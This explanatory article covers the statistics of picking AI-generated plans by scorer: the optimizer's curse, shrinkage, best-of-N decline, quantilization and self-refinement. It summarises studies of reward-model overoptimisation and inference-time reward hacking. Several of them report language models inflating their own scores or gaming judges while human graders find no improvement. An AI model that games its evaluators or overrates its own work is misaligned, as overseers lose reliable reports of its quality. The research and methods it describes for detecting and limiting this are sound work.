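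On one of the same benchmarks, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues, because they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. GPT-4o wrote fewer wrong programs, but the tests caught a smaller share of them.

Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass every right program. With f = 0.31, the precision is 97%. On a task the model gets right only 10% of the time, the precision drops to 26% if f stays the same. A weak model that is also right 10% of the time, but with f = 0.015, would have a precision of 88%. A better generator therefore helps most on tasks it can usually do, but people may be tempted to run a long search on the tasks it usually fails.

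For scorers that give a number, the problem may lie in the threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers that a large and a small Llama model gave to mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, the large model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, the large model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The large model had received higher scores for both right and wrong answers.

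A fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to adjust. No one in these studies has tried adjusting the threshold for plans, which would require knowing which of the new generator's plans are good. Keeping the old threshold is still hard to justify. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

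Even an unbiased numerical scorer overrates the plans that win, because a plan is more likely to win if the error in its score happens to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect its real value to be lower than the estimate, even when each estimate is right on average.

If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If the true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the average excess is still 0.54. The original article gave this excess as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler attributed in their 2007 correction to an error in their simulation.

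A loop that stops at a threshold compares each plan with a number instead of with other plans, but this also leads to overvaluation. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the overvaluation that arises whenever people accept an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what is already known about the options, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the true values of the generator's plans follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the scorer adds a constant bias η and normal error with variance τ². Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, give the expected true value of a plan with score y:

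expected v = μ + (σ² / (σ² + τ²)) × (y − η − μ)

The formula removes the constant bias and then pulls the score towards the generator's average, more strongly when the scorer is noisier. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If users choose plans by the shrunken values and the model is right, those plans are no longer worse than expected on average.

When μ and η are 0 and both variances are 1, a plan's expected true value is half its score. If the benchmark's true value is 2 and the loop stops at the first score above 2, it stops after about 13 tries. The plans it accepts have an average score of 2.64 and an average true value of 1.32, and only 18% of them are better than the benchmark. A plan needs a score of 4 to have an expected true value of 2, and reaching that score takes about 430 tries. With a perfect scorer, the loop would find a plan with a true value above 2 after about 44 tries.

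In the clinic example, suppose the generator's plans save 5 minutes on average, and both standard deviations are 2 minutes. The manager's plan truly saves 9 minutes. Plans that score above 9 score 10.3 on average but truly save an average of 7.6. The winning draft scored 12, so its expected saving is 8.5 minutes. It would have needed a score above 13 for its expected saving to beat the manager's plan.

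If the scorer is equally noisy for every plan, shrinkage lowers all the scores without changing their order. It can change the order when some plans are harder to score than others. A comment under the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice. A loop will similarly tend to favour unusual plans if the scorer's estimates for them are noisier.

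In other comments on the post, readers object that the correction depends on the prior, the assumed distribution of true values, and that nobody has said where to get one. A prior is easier to estimate in a loop than for most decisions, because the generator can write more plans for the same task and someone can judge a sample of them. The shape of the distribution matters as well as its average. When Iyengar forecast the success of picking the highest-scoring software patch, replacing the observed extremes of the scores with those of a normal curve turned a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate. Scores on a rubric that stops at 10 also can't follow the formula near the top, so it is safer there to look up how good the pilot plans with similar scores were.

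### Evidence from real projects

Highway construction provides a test on real projects, though people wrote the bids, not language models. California's transport department awarded 5,610 highway contracts between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest of about six bidders, and ended up paying $2.77 billion, or 11%, more than the winning bids. The lowest bid is the most likely to be too low, just as the highest score is the most likely to be too high.

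Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute 67% of the overrun to this selection effect and 24% to bids being too low in general, and leave 9% unexplained. They could separate the two effects because 131 projects had only one bidder, so the department could not choose between bids. The ranges are wide, 49% to 82% for selection and 0% to 45% for general bias. The model also treats the bids as independent estimates, but contractors can adjust their prices for strategic reasons.

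Looking only at the chosen projects would have hidden the difference. In one of their simulations, general bias caused 44% of the disappointment, but a standard regression on the chosen projects attributed all of it to general bias. A clinic that keeps records only of the plans it carried out would draw the same wrong conclusion about its scorer.

It might then raise the threshold too far. *Naive Calibration* (2022) describes an entrepreneur who notices that her accepted projects earn less than she estimated and raises her bar by the average shortfall. The higher bar admits only projects with more extreme estimates, so the shortfall grows and she raises the bar again. In the worked case with a benchmark of 2, the threshold would go from 2 to 3.3, then 3.9, and settle near 4.4 instead of 4. The loop would then need about 1,050 tries instead of 430. Subtracting a fixed amount is the wrong correction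 because the expected error depends on the score.

### The benchmark's own score

So far the benchmark's true value has been known, but in practice the loop usually scores the benchmark once and uses that score as its threshold. If the benchmark plan, truly worth 2, happens to score 1, the loop stops after about four tries with a plan worth 0.92 on average. If it happens to score 3, the loop runs for about 59 tries and returns a plan worth 1.75 on average.

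Scoring the benchmark several times before the loop starts and averaging the scores reduces this risk. The benchmark's score shouldn't be shrunk towards the average for the generator's plans, though, because the manager's plan didn't come from the generator. If the benchmark won an earlier loop, it needs fresh scores, since its winning score is probably too high.

The user must also decide how likely a plan should be to beat the benchmark before accepting it. A plan that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, the same as the benchmark, so it has only a 50% chance of being better. An 80% chance requires a score of 5.2, which takes about 8,200 tries, and a 90% chance requires 5.8, which takes about 50,000. These figures are based on a known benchmark value. If the value of 2 is an estimate from four noisy scores, the 80% threshold rises to about 5.5.

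Few people would run a search that long, and the normal curve is unreliable for results that rare. Reducing the noise makes more sense. If the loop scores every plan four times and the errors are independent, a plan with an average score of 3.0 has an 80% chance of being better than a benchmark known to be worth 2. The search then takes about 250 plans and 1,000 scorings.

A user who runs hundreds of loops and cares only about the overall average can set a lower threshold. With a single score per plan, a threshold of about 3.5 is enough for the returned plans to average 2, because the higher-scoring plans make up for those near the threshold. The clinic needs the stricter rule because it will carry out only one plan.

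### A procedure for running the loop

1. Run a pilot with the generator that will write the real plans. Have it write thirty or more for this task or similar ones, and ask someone who hasn't seen the scores to judge them. Count p, t and f. Small pilots leave a lot of doubt. If 27 of the 30 plans are bad and the scorer passes none of them, f could still be as high as 10%, which with p = 0.10 and t = 0.9 means a precision of only 50%.

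2. Compare the scores with the judgments across all the pilot plans, including the low-scoring ones, and work out how good a plan with a given score tends to be. Make the comparison within each task. On software issues, Iyengar found that pooling the scores from different issues made the scorer look better at separating good patches from bad ones than it was on any single issue, partly because the easier issues had higher scores overall.

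3. Set the threshold using the corrected scores, with a margin above the benchmark that matches the chance of success the user wants. The number of tries matters here too. When Iyengar's software agent had only one attempt per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a rejected good patch had no replacement. Stricter thresholds paid off from about four attempts.

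4. Fix the maximum number of tries before starting, using the harm a bad plan would do. If nothing passes, keep the benchmark. The clinic still has the manager's plan, so an empty result costs little beyond the search itself.

5. Score the winner again, in a new call without the earlier score or feedback, and judge it by the new score alone. In the worked case, the plans that passed with an average of 2.64 would average 1.32 the second time. Averaging the two scores gives 1.98, which is still too high. If the loop resumes whenever a plan fails this second check, the check becomes another threshold and the final score is again too high.

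Rescoring removes noise but not bias. If a program always gives the same plan the same score, rescoring repeats any error. Suppose instead that the scorer is a model, and that 80% of the error variance in the worked case comes from features it consistently overrates or underrates, and 20% from chance. The winning plans would average 2.38 on a second scoring, which would seem to confirm the first result, but their true value would still average 1.32.

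For the same reason, the scatter of repeated scores is a poor basis for shrinkage. It measures only the 20%, so the correction would be far too small. The pilot judgments capture both kinds of error.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, repeated scoring can even let more wrong answers through. In an artificial example from Iyengar, the scorer passes 60% of the wrong answers three times out of four and the rest one time in twenty. A single verdict passes 47% of the wrong answers, while a majority vote over many verdicts passes 60%. If the clinic's scorer gives higher scores to plans with weekly review meetings, running it ten times will make the manager more confident in a plan with a meeting that doesn't shorten the wait.

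## Deciding how many plans to try and which one to keep

Instead of stopping at the first plan that passes, the clinic could use best-of-N selection, which means generating a fixed number of plans, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. This needs no threshold, and the manager knows in advance how many plans will be generated and scored. But the number of plans matters more than in a loop that stops at the first pass, because every extra plan can replace the current winner. As plans are added, the winning score keeps rising, while the winner's true value may rise or fall.

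### How high a score luck can produce

Suppose all the plans are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution. The winner is then the plan with the most favorable error. The table shows how far the winner's score exceeds the plans' true quality, in standard deviations of the error.

| Plans scored | Average top score | Chance that the top score exceeds 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6% |
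| 10 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 99.8% |

If one score falls below s with probability F(s), all N scores fall below s with probability F(s)^N. The last column follows from this.

A score of 2.5 is therefore impressive for a single plan, ordinary for the best of 100 and disappointing for the best of 1,000. Readers need to know how many plans were tried to interpret the winning score. The count should include plans from abandoned runs and earlier versions of the prompt, as well as drafts that a colleague threw away. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue for reporting the budget, the stopping rule and the selection method with every result, because a measured success rate describes the whole system, not just the model.

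The same rule can set N, but only if the score is trustworthy. In *Probabilistic Optimality for Inference-time Scaling*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the smallest N that gives a specified chance of at least one score above a target. On a standard set of mathematics problems with a limit of 64 samples, one version of their method got 94.6% right, compared with 94.0% for ordinary best-of-N, and used less than half the tokens. On those problems, high scores mostly meant right answers. If the scores were pure noise, the same calculation would give N = 481 for a 95% chance that at least one plan scores above 2.5, and the highest-scoring plan would be no better than the first draft.

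### A correction from finance

An investment firm can test thousands of trading rules on past prices and advertise the one with the best record. Investors usually judge such a record by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns. In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the winner with the best result that N worthless rules would be expected to produce. They approximate that result as

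expected best by luck = σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 10, 100 and 1,000 trials, the formula gives 1.57, 2.53 and 3.26 times σ, close to the exact values in the table above. The method then converts the winner's margin over the formula's value into a confidence level, allowing for the length of the record and for skewed or extreme returns.

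The clinic can use the first step too. With its earlier figures (an average saving of 5 minutes and both standard deviations at 2 minutes), the top score among 100 equally good plans would be about 10 through luck alone. Because the plans do differ, the top score will average about 12.1. The winner is probably better than a typical draft, but its expected saving is only about 8.5 minutes, while the manager's plan saves 9. Passing the luck test therefore doesn't show that a plan beats the benchmark.

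For plans, σ should be the spread of the scoring errors, which the clinic can estimate from plans that someone has judged. The spread of the scores is larger because it includes the real differences between plans, and using it in the formula would make a typical winner seem to have won by luck alone. Near-copies again count as less than one trial each.

### When bad plans get the highest scores

So far, a higher score has meant a better plan on average. That fails if bad plans are over-represented among the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this for problems with right and wrong answers. If each plan is good with probability p, a batch of n plans contains about np good plans and n(1 − p) bad ones. The loop keeps a good plan only if the highest-scoring good plan outscores every bad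 one.

If the scores in a group are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). In a small batch, the difference in means matters most. As the batch grows, the difference in spread matters more, and the group with the larger σ eventually has the higher top score, even if its mean is lower.

| Group with the higher average score | Group with the wider spread | Chance of keeping a good plan as N grows |
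|---|---|---|
| Good plans | Good plans, or no difference | Rises |
| Good plans | Bad plans | Rises, then falls |
| Bad plans | Good plans | Falls, then rises |
| Bad plans | Bad plans, or no difference | Falls |

The rise followed by a fall is the most deceptive pattern, since a short trial would look encouraging. It could arise at the clinic if most bad plans are obviously weak but a few are full of the management language that the scorer overrates. Setting the two top scores equal gives a rough crossover:

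n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

When the means differ by 1, n* is about 260 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. A small error in estimating the standard deviations can therefore change n* a thousandfold.

The best number of plans to try can be far below n*, although the two were close in simulations by Yano and colleagues. Suppose that 20% of plans are good, that good plans' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that bad plans' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Here n* is again about 260. The chance of keeping a good plan rises from 20% with one plan to about 38% with 20, then falls to 32% with 260 and 26% with 1,000.

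In this case, a plan that scores 2.5 has a 40% chance of being good, while a plan that scores 5 has a 15% chance. In general, a formula from Iyengar shows that as N grows, the success rate of keeping the top-scoring plan approaches the share of good plans at the very top of the score range. If the clinic's pilot shows such a decline at high scores, the clinic should keep the plan whose score has the best record, here the one nearest 2.5. In large batches, the success rate would then approach 40% instead of falling sharply. The pilot needs enough judged plans with high scores to reveal the decline.

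### How often the decline happens

Yano and colleagues tested their account on 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of pairs. In 71% of pairs, right answers scored higher on average but the scores of wrong answers varied more, which is the condition for an eventual fall.

Averaged over all problems, however, more samples still helped. For four reward models with full results, raising the limit 256-fold, from 32 samples to 8,192, increased the share of right answers by only 2.8 to 6.0 percentage points. Evidently, the condition for a fall is met more often than accuracy actually falls at realistic sample counts, and gains on some problems can offset losses on others.

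The early-stopping rule needs no labels. After at least 32 samples, it fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores and treats the higher-scoring group as the right answers. If the lower-scoring group has the wider spread and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of samples so far, the loop stops sampling and returns the highest-scoring sample so far.

At the limit of 8,192 samples, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the samples with these four reward models. It raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points with one of them and changed it by less than 0.1 points with the others. On the problems where accuracy declined, the first model's success rate fell from 19.0% at 32 samples to 5.7% at 8,192 without the rule and to 11.6% with it.

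The rule treats the higher-scoring group as the good one, which is doubtful for plans. At the clinic, the two groups might be plans with and without review meetings, and the rule would then preserve the scorer's bias. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

### Reward-model overoptimisation and two remedies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall systematically in 2023. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then selected answers that scored well on the small models, or trained a model to produce such answers, and tracked how the large model rated them.

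For best-of-N, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes the large model's rating as d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the scorer and d measures how far selection has moved the output away from the generator's usual answers. The square of d is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d is 1.2 for 10 samples and 2.4 for 1,000. Because d only doubles over that range, a trial with 5, 10 and 20 plans may miss a decline that would appear with 1,000.

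Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that any method that only samples and scores plans must, in the worst case, fall short of always returning a good one. The minimum shortfall depends on how rarely the generator writes good plans and on the scorer's average squared error over the generator's own output. For example, if 1 plan in 100 is good and the squared error averages 0.0016 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.1.

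An average error of 0.0016 can come entirely from one serious mistake, such as giving full marks to a kind of worthless plan that makes up 1 in 625 drafts. A best-of-1,000 search would include at least one such plan about 80% of the time. A low average error on ordinary drafts is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe for a large search.

"Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?" proves that best-of-N, which generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, can do as well as any method if N is right and the generator's coverage of good answers meets a strict condition, but that it gets worse once N is too large. The paper proposes an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which accepts candidates at random with probabilities that depend on their scores, and penalises returning rare answers much more often than the generator produces them. Its performance provably does not deteriorate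 as N grows. On school mathematics problems with one reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. The user still has to choose the strength of the penalty.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm for stopping at the setting where true value peaks. HedgeTune calculates that setting from a set of answers that have both a score and a trusted rating. It can tune N directly, or tune a softer rule that picks among n candidates with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). This rule ranges from a random choice at λ = 0 to the top scorer at very large λ. HedgeTune can also tune Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random around a chosen average. In the paper's illustration, it found the peak for all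 three methods.

The method relies on a theorem that the true value of the kept plan changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The published theorem covers any bounded measure of true value, which is too general. Suppose the lowest-scoring 90% of plans are good, the next 9.9% are bad, and the rest are good except for the top one in a million. The chance of keeping a good plan is then 90% with one draft, 7% with 30, 99% with 5,000 and nearly zero with ten million. The result does hold if a plan's true value changes direction at most once as its score increases. That is plausible for many scorers, but the user should plot judged quality against score before relying on a single peak.

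Neither paper tests plans. HedgeTune is closer to something the clinic could use because it needs only drafts that have already been judged, but its answer is no more reliable than those judgments.

### Choosing at random among the top plans

Another way to limit the scorer's influence is to pick a plan at random from the top-scoring tenth of the batch. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed this kind of rule in 2016 and called it quantilization. However wrong the scorer is, the expected harm from the chosen plan is at most ten times that of a plan picked at random from the whole batch.

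Let H be the average harm done by a plan taken straight from the generator, counting harmless plans as zero. The clinic scores N independent plans and picks at random from the top m, so the fraction is q = m/N. The harm in those m plans cannot exceed the harm in the whole batch, which is N × H on average. Dividing by m gives

expected harm ≤ (N × H) / m = H / q

Picking from the top tenth multiplies the expected harm, H, by at most ten, whether the batch holds 100 plans or 1,000. Best-of-N picks only the top plan (m = 1), so its bound is N times H, which grows with every plan added.

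Suppose 1 draft in 1,000 removes the clinic's urgent appointments without saying so, and the scorer gives such drafts top marks. If you generate 1,000 drafts and keep the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that it removes the urgent appointments. Picking at random from the 100 highest-scoring drafts lowers that chance to at most 1%.

Picking a random plan from the top tenth is safer but saves less time. With the clinic's usual figures, it saves 7.5 minutes on average, while the best of 1,000 plans saves 9.6. The manager's current plan saves 9, so the cautious rule would usually give her a worse one.

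The bound is useful when a harm is severe but rare in the generator's ordinary drafts. For common faults, it is too loose to help. If a fifth of the drafts contain a useless review meeting, the bound for q = 0.1 is 200%. The manager also needs an estimate of H, and thirty harmless drafts are too few to show that the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The guarantee covers only independent drafts, since a plan rewritten to raise its score is no longer an ordinary sample from the generator.

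*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar trade-off for scorers that only pass or fail a candidate. It limits how far the returned answers may depart from the generator's usual output. The analysis favours rejection sampling, which sometimes accepts a candidate that failed the check, when this limit is tight, and best-of-N when it is loose. Loosening the limit further eventually stops helping, because the scorer's precision caps how good the answers can be.

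### Whether to search for the highest-rated plan at all

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a series of posts in 2022 that nobody should design an AI system to find the plan that an evaluator rates highest. Any evaluator makes mistakes on some inputs, and among all possible plans, some will be worded or arranged so as to get an enormous score without being good. These can outscore every good plan, so a search for the highest rating is in effect a search for the evaluator's worst mistakes. A more powerful search makes the problem worse, and correcting the evaluator helps only until the search finds the next mistake. Turner would rather have systems that aim for the outcome itself, and so have no reason to look for inputs that fool their own judgment.

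One reply is that searching every possible plan and carrying out the highest-rated one is itself a plan, and a good evaluator would rate it badly. An evaluator that accounts for its own weaknesses should give it a low score because such a search would probably find a plan that exploits them. A system guided by that evaluator would search less widely, or improve the evaluator first. People do something similar when they look for patterns in their past mistakes or ask a friend before acting on an exciting idea.

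The reply works only if someone asks the evaluator about the search. In an ordinary loop, the evaluator sees one plan at a time, and the code doesn't prompt it to judge whether scoring another 10,000 is wise. Even if it were prompted, the evaluator would have to identify its own errors, and one that overrates review meetings may not detect that it does. In practice, the manager has to judge how much scoring is wise when she sets the budget.

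Turner's argument is about a search over all possible plans, but best-of-N scores only N drafts. If the generator writes a certain deceptive plan once in 10,000 tries, that plan will be the best of 20 at most 0.2% of the time, however highly it scores. A large search can also be safe if the checker is exact, as in the travel-planning search by Lee and colleagues. The argument is strongest for a wide search scored by overall judgment rather than an exact check, and for methods that let the generator learn what scores well. For twenty independent drafts, it is a reason to keep N modest.

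### Setting the budget from a pilot

Iyengar's SPLIT method chooses N from data. It starts with a pilot in which the generator writes several candidates for each of a set of tasks, usually between 8 and 64, and someone labels each candidate right or wrong. From the labels and the scorer's outputs, SPLIT estimates how much the tasks differ in difficulty, how often the scorer errs, and how often different generators fail on the same tasks. It then predicts the success rate of every option that fits the budget, such as more samples, another generator, extra scoring or a stricter threshold, and picks the best.

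To test the method, Iyengar ran the pilot on half of the tasks in each dataset and applied the chosen setting to the other half. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each chosen setting and the best setting in hindsight.

| Decision | Loss with SPLIT | Loss with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and number of samples, mathematics, simulated scorer | 0.54 | 12.35 (always use the strongest model) |
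| Generator and number of samples, programming, real tests | 0.62 | 0.94 (always use the strongest model) |
| Samples or more judging, science questions | 0.02 | 3.84 (always judge nine times) |
| Acceptance threshold, software repairs | 0.33 | 2.62 (always use 0.5) |

A version of SPLIT lost between 0.02 and 0.8 points across all settings, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The rule "always use the strongest model" did badly in mathematics because a small budget was not enough for even one sample from that model, while three samples from a smaller model reached 36%.

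The losses are small partly because SPLIT only has to rank the options correctly. In the mathematics test, its largest error in predicting a success rate averaged 11.1 points, but most of that error affected all the options alike. SPLIT should therefore be more reliable for helping the clinic decide whether to try 20 or 50 plans than for predicting how good the result will be.

These tests mostly concern loops that pass or fail candidates, and the evidence for keeping the top score is weaker. When Iyengar predicted how well top-score selection would work on software repairs, SPLIT was off by 3.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 for a simple curve fitted to the pilot. Whether to keep the top score also depends on the task. With one combined scorer, the top-scoring answer in mathematics was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when model judges chose the answer. On science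 questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when a single judge chose.

A clinic with one problem to solve cannot run a pilot across hundreds of tasks, but it can have someone judge a batch of drafts and work out how smaller batches would have done. Rank M judged plans by score. In a random batch of N from these, the plan ranked i wins with probability

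C(M − i, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each plan's judged value by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected value of best-of-N.

Suppose five plans, ranked from highest to lowest score, save 4, 9, 8, 6 and 4 minutes according to the judge. A single random plan saves 6.2 minutes on average. The higher-scoring of two random plans saves 6.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of three saves 5.9. The highest-scoring of all five saves only 4, because it is tied for the worst plan. On these figures, the clinic should draw two plans. Five plans are far too few to rely on, but the calculation is the same for forty.

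The number of plans tried in a run should not be much larger than the number of drafts judged in the pilot, because a small pilot can miss rare errors that a larger run is likely to include. If the generator writes a dangerously overrated plan once in 200 drafts on average, a pilot of 40 drafts has an 82% chance of containing none, while a run of 200 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The clinic has judged 40 drafts, so it should keep N at 40 or below, or judge more drafts before raising it.

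## Refining a plan on the scorer's feedback

The clinic can use forty judged drafts to estimate how well its scorer rates plans written from the same prompt. That estimate doesn't apply to a plan that the loop has rewritten ten times, because such a plan contains many changes that the generator made in response to the scorer's comments.

Refinement can enlarge a scorer's bias in several ways. The written feedback describes what would raise the score, so the generator doesn't have to find it by chance. The clinic's weekly meeting came from such a comment. If the loop keeps a revision only when the score rises, it also tends to keep the scoring errors that favoured that revision. The next round starts from the revised plan and can add more errors, whereas best-of-N selection keeps favourable errors only once per batch.

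### A model of growing bias

Suppose the clinic's plan already includes the obvious improvements, so further edits reduce the real saving on average. Each edit changes the real saving by a normally distributed amount with mean −0.3 minutes and standard deviation 0.5. It also changes the scorer's bias by an independent amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The change in score is the sum of the two, so it has a mean of −0.3 and a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The loop keeps an edit if the score rises, which happens 39% of the time. For a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of the positive values is

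μ + σ × φ(μ/σ) / Φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. Here the result is 0.79, so a kept edit adds 0.79 minutes to the score on average. That is 1.09 more than the average edit adds. Changes in the real saving make up a fifth of the variance, so they account for a fifth of the 1.09, or 0.22. This isn't enough to offset the average loss of 0.3. A kept edit therefore lowers the real saving by 0.08 minutes and raises the bias by 0.87.

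The scorer helps a little, since 43% of the edits the loop keeps improve the plan, compared with 27% of all edits. But if the generator proposes 20 edits, the loop keeps about 8, and the score rises by about 6 minutes even though the plan saves 0.6 minutes less than before.

The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Edits kept | Score per kept edit | Real saving per kept edit |
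|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 39% | +0.79 | −0.08 |
| Feedback reveals what the scorer overrates (the average edit adds 0.5 to the bias) | 57% | +0.97 | −0.15 |
| Feedback identifies real faults (the average edit adds 0.2 to the saving) | 57% | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| The scorer's bias varies half as much | 34% | +0.47 | +0.08 |

In this example, feedback about real faults and feedback about the scorer's preferences produce the same pattern of scores, so a manager who saw only the scores could not tell whether the plan was getting better or worse.

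Rescoring wouldn't help her either, since it exposes only noise. If the error were fresh noise in each comparison of two drafts, the loop would keep the same share of edits, but a second comparison would show an average change of −0.08 instead of +0.79. Noise also doesn't build up in the plan with each kept edit, as bias does. The final score contains the noise from only one scoring, however many rounds came before.

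Real revisions won't follow these numbers. Early edits often fix real faults, and a rubric that stops at 10 limits how far the score can rise. The numbers also don't account for the conversation between the two roles, which can inflate scores by itself.

### When the judge sees the earlier rounds

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* began with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. Jane Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each essay five times, with another instance of GPT-3.5 as the judge. In each round, the judge wrote comments and gave scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and the essay overall. The new version always replaced the old one, even if it scored lower, so the loop didn't select for high scores. Any inflation had to come from the feedback and the conversation.

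Three people graded every version using the same rubric. They never saw the conversation, and nobody graded two versions from the same run.

The judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's levelled off. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human graders found that rewrites after the first brought no further improvement or made the essay worse. When GPT-4 filled both roles, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds and the gap was smaller.

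The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three previous rounds. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of text can't explain this difference, because those two roles together had more to read than two roles that saw one round each. But there were only 23 essays per combination, so there may still be a real gap when the histories are unequal.

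Finally, GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the conversation history, and these scores did not affect later drafts. They stayed close to the human scores, so much of the inflation seems to have come from the conversation rather than from features of the essays that GPT-3.5 always overrates. Scoring the last draft in a new session would have exposed this inflation. In the worked model, the bias depends on the plan itself, so the same judge would give the same inflated score in a new session.

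### When only higher-scoring revisions survive

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a loop closer to the worked model. One model wrote a text, criticised it and revised it for up to ten rounds, and the loop accepted a revision only if the model's own score improved. At each step the model received only the latest text or feedback.

The researchers measured bias as the average of the model's score minus the true score. Because a few large errors in one direction can cancel many small ones in the other, they also measured distance skewness. It is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when every error is the same size and in the same direction.

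The main task was to translate 100 sentences into English from each of four languages: Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error subtracts 5, to a minimum of −25. The true score came mostly from BLEURT, a learned measure that compares a translation with a reference version. All six models overrated their own translations, and the bias grew with refinement. Over ten rounds, the BLEURT scores of GPT-4 and Gemini did not improve, although both models rated their revisions as better.

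A graduate student then scored 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before refinement and after ten rounds.

| Model | Student's score before | Student's score after | Model's own score before | Model's own score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.9 | −0.7 |

GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points on the 25-point scale, and its skewness rose from 0.452 to 0.692. By the end, GPT-4 rated its translations as almost perfect, though they were no better than the first ones. This check used only one annotator and one language, but its result agrees with BLEURT.

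One of the sentences was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 first translated it as four rats that had developed diabetes. A human and the model both scored this −11. After two revisions, the wording was slightly different, but the rats still had diabetes. The human score was still −11, while GPT-4's score rose to 0, which is perfect.

The revisions made the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure, while their overall quality stayed the same. In the clinic example, the revised plan would be better written, but the wait would still be 50 minutes.

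Refinement worked better on a task where faults were easy to identify. The models had to write a text that contained about thirty given words. GPT-3.5 managed this in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round. Its own estimate of its progress rose much faster than its actual performance, which then stopped improving. In mathematics, the models also became more biased towards their own solutions over the rounds.

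The effect was weaker in larger models. The bias of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model levelled off after the fifth round, while the bias of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions kept growing.

Accurate feedback from outside helped more. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's criticism with reports from InstructScore, a program that had access to the reference translation. The reports gave the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction. All three models tested with these reports produced better translations over five rounds, according to BLEURT. GPT-4's translation about the mice went from −11 to −2 and then −1 on the human scale. BLEURT uses the same reference translations as the feedback, so it isn't a fully independent check. A clinic has no reference plan, although it can supply some of the facts.

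### Training on an evaluator's answers

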